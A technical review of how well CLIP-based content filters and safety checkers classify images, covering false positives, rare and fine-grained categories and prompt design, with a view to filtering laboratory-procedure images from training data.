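Leu and colleagues ran the safety checker, LAION's NSFW detector and an older pixel-based classifier on three sets of harmless images, so every flag was a false positive.

| Harmless images | Safety checker | LAION's detector | Pixel classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11,685 photographs without people | 131 (1.1%) | 1 (0.01%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| 11,628 photographs with people (MSCOCO) | 144 (1.2%) | 249 (2.1%) | 49 (0.4%) |
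| 11,106 web images with people (GCC) | 520 (4.7%) | 834 (7.5%) | 68 (0.6%) |

The two filters that use CLIP made different mistakes. LAION's detector flagged 18.5% of the web images of women and 0.7% of the images of men, and it seemed to react mainly to women's faces. The safety checker's rates were much closer, at 5.5% for women and 4.1% for men. It also wrongly flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and donuts, while neither of the other classifiers flagged any of the pictures that showed only food.

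A laboratory filter could flag the wrong images whether it uses text prompts or is trained on example images. A prompt about burettes might flag beer taps and hospital drips, and a detector trained mostly on people in white coats might flag pharmacists and dentists.

Leu and colleagues did not measure recall, partly because they lacked a well-labelled set of explicit images. The pixel classifier's low rates could just mean that it flags very few images.

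### UnsafeBench

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested the checker on safe and unsafe images. They took 11 unsafe categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam. Using 158 related keywords, they searched for real images in LAION-5B and AI-generated ones in the Lexica gallery.

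Two of the researchers labelled each of the 12,932 results, and a third joined in when they disagreed. They dropped images that were too unclear to judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study tested five conventional classifiers and three multimodal language models. The conventional classifiers were the safety checker, LAION's NSFW detector, NudeNet (trained on pixels), MultiHeaded (trained on the CLIP embeddings of 800 AI-generated images) and Q16 (which learns its prompts). The language models were LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. Each language model answered three differently worded prompts about every image, and the majority answer was used as its classification.

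The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score is high only if both are high. A dash means that Qu and colleagues considered the category outside the classifier's scope. The last three columns combine real and AI-generated images.

| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, AI-generated | Violence | Illegal activity | Hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety checker | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
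| LAION's detector | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.43 | – | 0.29 |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

On real sexual images, the safety checker beat all the trained detectors, and only GPT-4V did better. This is the best evidence for using prompt scores as a filter. It is consistent with the earlier finding by Radford and colleagues that classifiers trained on enough labels beat prompts, because those classifiers learned from the same categories they were tested on, whereas the detectors in UnsafeBench had learned from labels made by people with different ideas of what is unsafe.

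The test may also have favoured CLIP. Searches of LAION-5B rely on CLIP embeddings, so an unsafe image that CLIP fails to connect with its keyword was less likely to be included. Unsafe images also made up 40% of the test set, which makes precision much higher than it would be on a random web collection. The safe images, however, were probably harder to classify than average, because they too had come up in a search for unsafe content.

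The checker did worse on AI-generated images, although it was designed for them. Qu and colleagues attribute such drops partly to artistic styles and grids of several small pictures, both common on Lexica.

GPT-4V had the best overall score, but it cost about 20 dollars and took 50 minutes for every 1,000 images. At that price, a billion images would cost 20 million dollars. Its overall F1 also varied with the prompt's wording, from 0.61 when it was asked only whether an image was safe to 0.68 and 0.71 with two prompts that defined the unsafe categories.

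### Q16, a filter that learns its prompts

Q16 is halfway between a prompt filter and a trained detector. It is named after Question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about content that might offend or distress people. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) started with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". They embedded both with CLIP and assigned each image to the sentence with the closer embedding. This worked about as well as a conventional image model with a final layer trained on all their labelled images.

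They then used those images to improve the two text embeddings, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. The labels came from a research collection in which 2,716 people had rated pictures as morally good or bad. Training adjusted the numbers in the two embeddings until bad pictures were closer to one and good pictures to the other. Accuracy rose above 90% with 60 labelled images and reached 96.3% with about 1,500. However, the test left out pictures with middling ratings, which would be common in a web collection.

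The learned embeddings no longer correspond to any sentence that a person could read. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the learned embeddings for bad and good, both scaled to length 1, Q16 calls an image bad when

$$x\cdot z_1>x\cdot z_2,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad x\cdot(z_1-z_2)>0$$

This is a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, the simplest kind of trained detector. It differs in that its training starts from a written description, which may be why so few examples were enough.

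Qu and colleagues compared learned prompts with linear classifiers by training both on 80% of UnsafeBench. On the remaining 20%, the linear classifiers had an F1 of 0.86 and the learned prompts 0.69. On five other datasets, the linear classifiers' scores average 0.70 and the learned prompts' 0.80. (The paper prints an average of 0.752 for the linear classifiers, which is still lower than the learned prompts' average.) A developer who trains and tests a laboratory detector on images from the same source could therefore overestimate how well it will work elsewhere.

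Schramowski and colleagues also ran Q16 on ImageNet, where it flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million images. The largest group was gas masks, with 797 images flagged, more than half of the gas mask images in the dataset. Guillotines and revolvers came next, and the filter also flagged hundreds of images of ticks and spiders. A laboratory filter with a prompt about danger could similarly wrongly flag goggles, respirators and fume hoods. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing images based on Q16 alone and recommend that people review the ones it flags.

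### Comparisons from 2025 and later

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes the safety checker as a baseline. On 1,000 images of nudity, the checker caught 86.4%, NudeNet 91.2% and LAION's detector 97.3%. This ranking is the reverse of the one in UnsafeBench, but the test had no safe images, so it did not measure false alarms. LAION's detector seems to catch more nudity but also to flag more harmless pictures of people.

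Some of these differences may come from the thresholds. The supplement to *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* reports results at different thresholds for the paper's own classifier, which does not use prompts. On a mixed set of safe and unsafe images, raising the threshold from 0.53 to 0.54 reduced false positives from 16.5% to 3.6% but increased the share of unsafe images it missed from 6.8% to 23.1%.

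Prompts did poorly in a test by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion and had three experts label each one for nudity, violence and horror. The results for horror were:

| Method | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, best of four prompts | 48% | 0.53 |
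| MultiHeaded (trained on CLIP embeddings) | 16% | 0.26 |
| A model that answers yes-or-no questions about images | 95% | 0.84 |

Unlike the safety checker, the CLIP method chose one of four prompts, for nudity, violence, horror or "an image", so a picture that was both violent and horrifying could count as only one. Separate thresholds would avoid that problem, though the method might still do worse than the question-answering model. MultiHeaded did even worse than the prompts, which again suggests that a trained detector is of little use if its training labels don't match the target.

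Researchers have begun to replace the older filters with multimodal language models. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises NudeNet and Q16 for their fixed vocabularies and instead uses Qwen3-VL-8B with a prompt that lists ten categories. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) still uses the older filters and labels an image unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it. Qu and colleagues had measured an F1 of 0.67 for that combination on the categories it covers.

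### From nudity to laboratory procedures

Nudity is an unusually easy target for a prompt filter. It is visible by definition and common on the web, so CLIP's training data probably included many examples with captions that named what they showed. Pictures of titrations are much rarer, and the feature that identifies them may be a small detail in a busy picture. Prompts would therefore probably find a particular laboratory procedure less reliably than the checker's figure of 0.83 on real sexual images suggests.

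The scores for illegal activity may be a closer guide, because whether an act is illegal often depends on facts the picture doesn't show. Q16 scored 0.57 in that category and GPT-4V scored 0.78. But Q16 had learned a general idea of moral badness, so prompts written for the category might do better.

The checker's design transfers to laboratory images more easily than its accuracy does. A laboratory filter could use several prompts for each procedure and give each prompt its own threshold. The special-care rule could also help. A match with "a laboratory bench" could lower the threshold for "a person titrating", so that a doubtful picture is flagged in a laboratory but not in a bar. Contrast prompts such as "a bartender pouring a drink" might remove some of the remaining false alarms.

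False alarms would do more damage in a training set than in an image generator, where the user can try again. At the checker's false-positive rate of 1.1% on photographs without people, a filter would remove 11 million harmless images from every billion. Pictures of glassware, instruments and science lessons would probably be removed most often, because they look most like the target.

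## CLIP's accuracy on fine-grained and rare categories

Fine-grained categories differ from each other only in small visual details. Many laboratory procedures differ this way, and most of those are also rare in web images. Researchers have tested CLIP on fine-grained categories since 2021, mostly with birds, flowers, cars and aircraft. In these tests CLIP picks the best label from a list, so the results show how well it separates similar things but not what threshold a filter should use.

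### The 2021 results

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP with prompts on 27 datasets. They compared it with a simple classifier trained on each dataset's own labels, using the output of a ResNet-50, an older image model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. CLIP scored higher on 16 of the 27. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model on six fine-grained datasets. The comparison in the last column used a version of the same model with slightly higher resolution.

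| Dataset | CLIP with prompts | Compared with the ResNet-50 classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.5% | close |
| Dishes | 92.9% | over 20 points better |
| Flower species | 78.7% | over 10 points worse |
| Car models | 77.3% | over 20 points better |
| Bird species | 48.3% | close |
| Aircraft variants | 36.1% | over 10 points worse |

Fine detail alone doesn't explain these differences. Pet breeds can look very alike, yet CLIP identified them with more than 90% accuracy. People got 53.7% right without seeing any examples and 75.7% after seeing one picture of each breed.

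Radford and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered more. They trained two small CLIP models on equally large datasets, one from the photo-sharing site Flickr and one from their own broader web collection. The two models had nearly the same average accuracy with prompts across all the test datasets (29.6% and 30.0%), but each did better on different ones.

| Dataset | Flickr data, prompts | Web data, prompts | Flickr data, trained classifier | Web data, trained classifier |
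| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 19.9% | 4.5% | 47.4% | 35.3% |
| Flower species | 48.6% | 21.7% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Car models | 3.8% | 10.9% | 31.4% | 50.3% |

Their explanation is that photographers on Flickr like birds and flowers, while cars are more common in the web collection.

The flower results also show that a prompt can fail even when the image embedding is good. With text prompts, the web-trained model classified only 21.7% of the flowers correctly, but a classifier trained on its embeddings reached 89.8%. The embeddings must have contained most of the visual differences between the species, but the model lacked the links between the species and their names. The same could happen with a procedure that often appears in pictures but seldom under its proper name, such as a titration captioned "chemistry practical".

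Prompts did better on actions, which is encouraging for a filter meant to find images of procedures. Using a single frame from each video, CLIP beat the ResNet-50 classifier by 14.5 points on Kinetics-700, a large human-action dataset. Radford and colleagues think this is because captions contain verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are nouns. But the actions in such datasets often look very different from one another. UCF101, which they also used, includes diving and brushing teeth, which are much easier to tell apart than two ways of using a burette.

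*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP is poor at distinguishing car models, flower species and aircraft variants compared with specialised models. The researchers were confident that CLIP was still near chance on "many, many, tasks". The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP scored 58.8% on a yes-or-no test for tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, where guessing gives about 50%. It scored 23.1% on a test with four possible answers about the distance to the nearest car.

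### Weak categories behind a good average

An average over many categories can be high even if CLIP never recognises some of them. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, calculated accuracy separately for each category. With plain category names as prompts, CLIP's ViT-B/16 model classified 64.1% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but it misclassified all 50 images in each of ten of the 1,000 categories.

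The next table uses averaged prompts and compares the accuracy on each whole dataset with the average for its ten weakest categories.

| Dataset | Categories | ViT-B/16, all | ViT-B/16, ten weakest | ViT-L/14, all | ViT-L/14, ten weakest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68.2% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.2% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 88.6% | 68.8% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| Dishes | 101 | 89.0% | 71.0% | 93.3% | 80.9% |
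| Flower species | 102 | 72.1% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 4.1% |
| Car models | 196 | 64.5% | 2.6% | 77.7% | 15.8% |
| Aircraft variants | 100 | 24.2% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 0.0% |

(The averages for ViT-L/14 differ a little from those of Radford and colleagues, most of all on aircraft, probably because of differences in prompts and scoring.)

With ViT-L/14, accuracy on aircraft averaged 31.6% across all categories but 8.9% on the weaker half, so the better half averaged about 54%. A developer who knew only the overall figure would misjudge the accuracy for almost any particular aircraft.

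A filter has only a few targets, so CLIP's average accuracy across many categories can be misleading. Suppose a developer tests CLIP on 100 laboratory procedures, and it scores 84% on 95 of them and 0% on the other five. Its average is about 80%, but this is irrelevant if the filter is meant to catch those five.

A filter with a similarity threshold can still catch images from a category on which CLIP has zero accuracy when choosing from a list of labels. A photograph of a titration might score 0.27 with "a titration" and 0.28 with "rinsing a burette". CLIP would choose the wrong label, but the photograph would still pass a threshold of 0.25 for titration. Photographs of people rinsing burettes would probably pass it too, so the developer would have to choose between missing titrations and removing a lot of harmless pictures.

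Some of the zero scores on ImageNet are due to labelling errors in the dataset. Volkov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its labels have problems. Only 32% of the pictures labelled "polecat" show one, so a model that recognised every polecat would still get a low score in that category. Labelling errors are a less plausible explanation for CLIP's low accuracy on dozens of aircraft categories.

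Shao and colleagues also propose a way to find weak categories. Let $H_{ij}$ be the average similarity between images of category $i$ and the prompt for category $j$. The margin for category $i$ is

$$M_i=H_{ii}-\max_{j\neq i}H_{ij}$$

A small or negative margin means that some other prompt fits the images about as well as the right one, or better. The images were sorted by CLIP's own guesses to avoid the need for labels. A filter with one prompt needs a different margin because it scores many kinds of image against the same text. For a titration filter, the margin would be $H_{ii}-\max_{j\neq i}H_{ji}$, the gap between the score of titration images and that of the highest-scoring other kind of image, all measured against the titration prompt. CLIP's guesses would be unreliable in the categories it confuses, so a developer would want labelled images to calculate this margin.

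Better prompt wording helps the weak categories only slightly. Shao and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model, to describe the categories with the lowest margins, and gave more weight to the prompt templates with the best margins. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, this raised accuracy on the ten weakest categories from 1.2% to 5.2% and on the 100 weakest from 21.3% to 24.0%, while overall accuracy fell from 68.2% to 67.7%. On flowers and aircraft, accuracy on the ten weakest categories stayed at zero.

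Prompts chosen for their average accuracy can lower accuracy on the weakest categories. When Shao and colleagues replaced the single prompt "A photo of a ..." with an average of 80 prompts, ImageNet accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.2%, but accuracy on the ten weakest categories fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. A developer should therefore compare prompts on the procedures the filter is for rather than on a general benchmark.

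### How accuracy depends on frequency

The main proposed explanation for CLIP's low accuracy on some categories is that its training data contained too few examples of them. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* by counting how often 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets appear in the training data. Most of the concepts were objects, but some were places or actions.

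They counted each concept in three steps:

1. They indexed the words in all the captions, reducing each word to its basic form, and looked up the captions that contained every word of the concept.
2. They ran RAM++, a model that tags images with items from a given list, to find the images that showed the concept.
3. They counted the pairs that appeared in both results, where the caption named the concept and the picture showed it.

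The third step is needed because captions often don't match their pictures. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in a Flickr dataset, the caption and the picture shared none of the listed concepts.

Udandarao and colleagues did this for five training datasets, the smallest with 3 million pairs and the largest with 400 million. They then compared the counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP, accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time the frequency of a concept was multiplied by a fixed factor. With $f$ for the frequency, the relationship is roughly

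$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Suppose $b$ is 10 points and CLIP recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 examples. It would need 10,000 examples to reach 50% and a million to reach 70%. The first 9,000 extra examples add as much accuracy as the last 900,000. The same pattern held for finding images from a text description, which is closer to what a filter does than choosing between labels.

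CLIP might also do well on common concepts because its training data contains near-copies of the test images. A large number of training images of dogs, for example, probably includes some that closely resemble the dogs in the test set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that such resemblance matters. Their CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. But when they removed the training images that were closer to the test images than anything in ImageNet's own training set, accuracy fell only slightly.

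Udandarao and colleagues borrowed a pruning method from that study as a control. They started with 200 million pairs from LAION, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets and evaluated models trained on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. They found the same trend in models trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, which had a different mix of concepts from the web. These controls make it unlikely that near-copies or a quirk of web data produced the whole effect.

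These results do not show that a concept's frequency in the training data is the only cause of differences in accuracy. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. A worm snake, one of the rare concepts in the study, looks much like other small brown snakes and might be difficult even with as many training pictures as there are of dogs. Radford and colleagues' experiment with Flickr and web data helps address this because only the training data changed and the test images stayed the same. It also favours frequency as an explanation, although they inferred the number of birds and cars in each dataset rather than counting them.

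More than two-thirds of the concepts in the study had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. Correlations between the datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, but the number of LAION captions that mention titration, pipetting or gel electrophoresis should therefore be a reasonable guide to how common those subjects were in it. Before anyone labels an image, a developer can search the captions with little effort to identify the prompts most likely to fail. The search would miss pictures with uninformative captions, but CLIP would have learned little about the procedure's name from those.

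To test CLIP on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a dataset called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent ones, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded 130,000 images, cleaned them and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tried did much worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The dataset is a reasonable stand-in for uncommon laboratory work, which probably also has few captioned pictures, but it includes many more animals than a laboratory filter needs to recognize.

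### Rare concepts that CLIP recognises anyway

The trend line describes averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, and a single concept can be far above or below it. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports exceptions for a CLIP model trained only on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. By the paper's count, 29 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories appeared in fewer than ten captions, yet the model had an accuracy of at least 50% on 12 of them.

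| Times in captions | Categories | With accuracy of 50% or more | Range of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% to 98% |
| 3 to 5 | 12 | 7 | 10% to 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 11 | 4 | 0% to 82% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 20% and 48% |

The average over all 29 is about 48%. Within this group, frequency is a poor guide to accuracy.

The five categories that Wen and colleagues name suggest that accuracy also depends on how distinctive a category looks. Accuracy was 72% for the potter's wheel, which had one caption, and 6%, 20%, 22% and 48% for the other four, which are all dog breeds. A potter's wheel looks like little else in ImageNet, and the model had probably seen plenty of pictures of pottery with other captions. The curly-coated retriever, the breed with 6%, looks like many of ImageNet's other dogs. CLIP might therefore recognise a distinctive laboratory set-up even if few captions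 mention it, but have more trouble telling apart two steps that use the same glassware.

The counts may be too low. Wen and colleagues matched category names and synonyms against captions, and they acknowledge that they could have missed some cases. But a category with a few dozen unnoticed examples would still be very rare among 15 million pairs. They counted only captions, whereas Udandarao and colleagues also required the concept to appear in the picture.

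CLIP's training method partly explains this. A conventional classifier compares every image with all its categories at every step, so it learns to favour the common ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch, which contain a small and changing selection of concepts. When a rare concept comes up, many of the common concepts it could be confused with are absent. Wen and colleagues tested this by training conventional classifiers with a random selection of categories at each step. Those classifiers became much less biased towards common categories, and about 100 categories at a time worked best.

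Language also helps CLIP with rare categories. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues removed all, or all but one, of the training images for some categories in a small dataset. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest failed on those categories, but a model that kept the text encoder of an existing, fully trained CLIP did much better, apparently because that encoder already placed the categories' names near related ones. More descriptive captions also made CLIP more accurate and less dependent on how often a category appeared in the training data. A prompt for a rare procedure may therefore work better if it names familiar parts, such as "a glass tube with a tap above a flask", instead of relying on the technical term.

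The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues also found lower average accuracy on rare categories, but accuracy varied widely and the effect weakened with more training data. For models trained on at least 400 million pairs, frequency had little connection with accuracy on most of their datasets. The exceptions were bird species, flower species and satellite images, and birds and flowers are the fine-grained datasets most like the problem of separating similar procedures. Wen and colleagues also point out that some ImageNet errors would remain however much data a model had, because the dataset has overlapping categories such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

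For a laboratory filter, a low caption count therefore suggests that CLIP may perform poorly on a procedure, but doesn't prove it. A developer would have to test each rare procedure separately, since CLIP might recognise nearly all pictures of one and almost none of another.

### Newer models

The newer models are clearly better on average. Volkov and colleagues compared the original CLIP with four later models of the same general design. They tested the models on ImageNet's test images and on a cleaner subset, the 73% of images whose labels the annotators agreed on.

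| Model | Year | All test images | Cleaner subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 2021 | 77.0% | 87.1% |
| SigLIP | 2023 | 83.0% | 91.9% |
| RADIOv2.5 | 2024 | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 2023 | 84.4% | 93.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 85.0% | 92.9% |

On the cleaner subset, SigLIP 2 makes 45% fewer errors than CLIP, so the eight-point rise on the full set understates the improvement. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, does slightly better than SigLIP 2 on this subset. The newer models differ so little that a developer could reasonably choose between them based on speed or a test with laboratory pictures.

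These are averages over ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which are mostly everyday objects and animals. The best evidence on whether accuracy improved as much for rare concepts comes from the Let It Wag! dataset. Among the larger models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. If that pattern extends to SigLIP 2, its eight-point lead over CLIP on ImageNet would correspond to a lead of nearly 13 points on rare concepts. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that better models are closing the gap.

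A larger CLIP model can raise accuracy on fine-grained datasets while helping their weakest categories less. In tests by Shao and colleagues, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raised overall accuracy by 7 points each on ImageNet, flowers and aircraft, and by 13 on cars. The ten weakest categories also gained 13 points on cars, but only 4 on flowers and none on aircraft. Both models date from 2021 and learned from the same data, so these gains come from the larger model. Newer models also have more or better training data, which might help the weakest categories more.

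More training data changes the kind of mistake CLIP makes. Wen and colleagues found that in models trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs, the failing categories were hard to distinguish from most others. In models trained on at least 400 million, they were well separated from most categories and confused only with a few similar ones. A model trained on the larger datasets is therefore less likely to mistake a titration for cooking, but it may still mistake it for another procedure that uses a burette. Such mistakes don't matter to a developer who wants to remove all bench work, but they are a serious problem for one who wants to remove a single procedure and keep the rest of school chemistry.

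Prompt choice still matters with the newest models. Volkov and colleagues calculated that SigLIP 2's accuracy on ImageNet would rise from 85.0% to 90.0% if it used the best of eight prompt templates for each category. They chose the templates using the test answers, so nobody could achieve this gain without labels. Some of the gain is spurious. For polecats, the best template was "a origami polecat", with 84% accuracy against 52% for the next best, even though none of the pictures show origami. Most of the pictures labelled "polecat" show something else, so the prompt probably fits the labelling mistakes better than it fits polecats. A developer who picks laboratory prompts by their results on carelessly labelled images could also end up with prompts that fit the labelling mistakes.

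CLIP turns a whole picture into one embedding, which can lose small features. Embedding parts of the picture separately can recover some of that detail. In *CLIP-Guided Label-Free Discriminative Region Scoring for Fine-Grained Classification*, Zhu (2026) cut random rectangles out of each picture, embedded them with the small ViT-B/32 model, and trained a classifier on the embeddings of the crops and the whole picture together. The next table compares this with a classifier trained on the whole picture alone. The last column keeps only the five crops that seemed most informative, chosen using CLIP's own prediction of the category.

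| Dataset | Whole picture | With the average of all crops | With the five best crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 45.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Aircraft variants | 45.5% | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| Car models | 77.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Flower species | 88.3% | 89.9% | 91.4% |

Most of the gain on birds came from adding the crops, and choosing among them added only three points. Crops also worked better than regions that a segmentation model cut out along object outlines, perhaps because a crop keeps some of the surroundings. All these classifiers needed labelled training images, so the results are not prompt scores, but a developer could also score crops against a prompt. A crop around a burette tap would presumably match "a hand turning a burette tap" better than a photograph of the whole classroom would.

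The drawback of cropping is that every crop has to go through the image encoder. Even five crops per picture, in addition to the picture itself, require six times the computation and six times the storage for embeddings. That would be a lot for billions of images but manageable for a much smaller set that a broad laboratory prompt had already selected.

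## Whether a similarity score can answer yes or no about one description

A filter with a single prompt has to decide from one score whether a description is true of an image. Xu and colleagues tested whether a score is enough for this, using one benchmark that varies how broad the description is and another that varies how much detail it gives. Other researchers have tested whether the score responds to word order and to words such as "not", which matter to developers writing exceptions into a prompt.

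### One broad prompt or many specific ones

Most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are specific, such as "leopard". Xu and colleagues added 820 broader labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that a picture of a leopard also counts as a big cat, a feline and a mammal. They treated every label as a separate yes-or-no question.

They scored the broad labels in two main ways. The direct way compares the image with a prompt for the broad label itself. The other way compares it with the prompts for the most specific categories under that label and keeps the highest score:

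$$s_{\text{feline}}=\max(s_{\text{lion}},\,s_{\text{tiger}},\,s_{\text{leopard}},\ldots)$$

The results are in mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well scores rank correct items above incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 and without a threshold. At each correct item in a ranking, precision is the percentage of items up to that point that are correct. Average precision is the mean of those percentages, and mAP is the mean of average precision over many rankings.

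| Model | Specific labels | Broad labels, direct | Broad labels, highest specific score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.1 | 24.9 | 58.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.1 | 33.6 | 72.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 74.9 |
| UniCL, trained on ImageNet-21K | 26.3 | 38.2 | 41.2 |

With ViT-L/14, the specific prompts more than double the score for broad labels, and using a larger model doesn't close the gap. The gap is only 3 points for UniCL, which has a similar design to CLIP, when it is trained on a labelled dataset that includes many broad categories. Much of the difference is probably because web captions use the word "leopard" more often than "feline".

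Part of the problem is in CLIP's text encoder, which makes mistakes even when no image is involved. When Xu and colleagues used it to match each of 608 specific category names with the closest of 34 broad names, 61% of the matches were correct.

"A laboratory procedure" is a broad label of this kind, and few people would write it under a photograph. A filter should therefore do better with separate prompts for titration, pipetting, filtration and so on, flagging an image if any prompt scores high enough. Averaging the prompts' embeddings into one vector would take less computation but probably be less accurate, since averaging suits different wordings of one description better than different procedures. In a smaller test with the same 34 broad categories, CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right one 50% of the time from broad prompts and 73% from averaged specific prompts. Accuracy rose to 86% when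 the model chose a specific category, which was then matched to its broad one.

Splitting a category into more specific prompts helps only up to a point. The specific prompts improved results for 775 of the 820 broad labels, but not at level 16 of the hierarchy. That level is just above the most specific categories, which CLIP recognises poorly. "A titration" may therefore work better than separate prompts for titrations with phenolphthalein and with methyl orange.

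ImageNet also makes the method look better than it would on web data. Every picture in it belongs to one of the 1,000 listed categories, so the list of specific prompts is complete. Nobody can list every laboratory procedure, and the filter would catch an image of an unlisted procedure only if it resembled something on the list.

### Why a short, correct prompt can lose to a false caption

For the second benchmark, Xu and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a dataset with captions and object labels written by people. They mixed correct texts about each photograph with 100 false ones and ranked them all by similarity to the picture. The hardest false texts were true captions with one noun changed to name something not in the picture. The table gives the mAP of CLIP ViT-B/32.

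| Correct text | Against captions of random photographs | Against captions of photographs with some of the same objects | Against captions with one false noun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The photograph's own captions | 94.8 | 82.8 | 28.1 |
| A much longer description | 81.3 | 60.0 | 13.6 |
| A prompt listing all labelled objects | 74.4 | 50.1 | 7.2 |
| A prompt naming one object | 55.7 | 30.2 | 4.5 |

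A random ordering of one correct text and 100 false ones would give an mAP of about 5, so the 4.5 in the last row is no better than chance. For a picture of a dog on a couch, the false caption "a dog and cow lying together on an orange couch" can easily score higher than the true caption "a picture with a dog".

The training loss helps explain this. If a model minimised CLIP's loss perfectly, the similarity of picture $x$ and text $y$, multiplied by the scale factor $t$, would equal

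$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction is how many times more often the picture and text occur together than they would by chance. A text that fits one picture in a hundred can make a given picture at most about a hundred times more likely, while a caption that fits one in a million can make it a million times more likely. Even a perfect model would therefore score a short label lower than a detailed caption when both are true.

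A perfect model would also give the caption with the cow a low score. CLIP doesn't, presumably because few training batches contain the same scene with and without a cow. Very long descriptions score lower than ordinary captions because CLIP's training data contained few texts like them and because the model cuts off text after a few dozen words. Xu and colleagues conclude that scores are highest when a description is about as detailed as the training captions.

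This test ranks several texts against one picture, whereas a filter ranks many pictures against one text. A prompt that scores low with every picture can still work if it has its own threshold, as in the Stable Diffusion safety checker. Low scores become a problem when a filter compares prompts with each other. If "titration" is compared with the contrast prompt "a student in an apron pouring juice into a glass jug at a long table", the longer prompt has an advantage on any picture with a student and a table. A developer should write all the prompts at about the same level of detail, preferably that of an ordinary caption, such as "a student adding liquid from a burette to a flask".

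The weakness with false nouns affects even a single prompt. A photograph of a student pouring juice into a flask matches most of that burette caption, so it may score nearly as high as a real titration.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO, with short prompts as correct texts and altered captions as false ones. This raised the result on the hardest comparison from 4.5 to 29.1, and the result for true captions against altered ones from 28.1 to 75.7. But the training and the test used the same kinds of text. When long descriptions, which were not in the training, were compared with captions of random photographs, the fine-tuned model scored 78.5, slightly below the original CLIP's 81.3.

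### Comparing scores from different prompts

Taking the highest of several scores makes sense only if a given score means about the same for every prompt. *Open Vocabulary Multi-Label Video Classification* (2024) describes the same requirement for video, where one threshold has to work for all concepts. A system that learned to write its prompts still performed well on two unfamiliar datasets with a threshold chosen in advance, and did so more reliably than CLIP with its weights unchanged.

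SigLIP's loss gives its scores a fixed reference point, but this may not solve the problem. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday postures, found that SigLIP's scores were closer together than those of CLIP-type models and more sensitive to prompt wording. SigLIP's confidence also matched its accuracy less closely.

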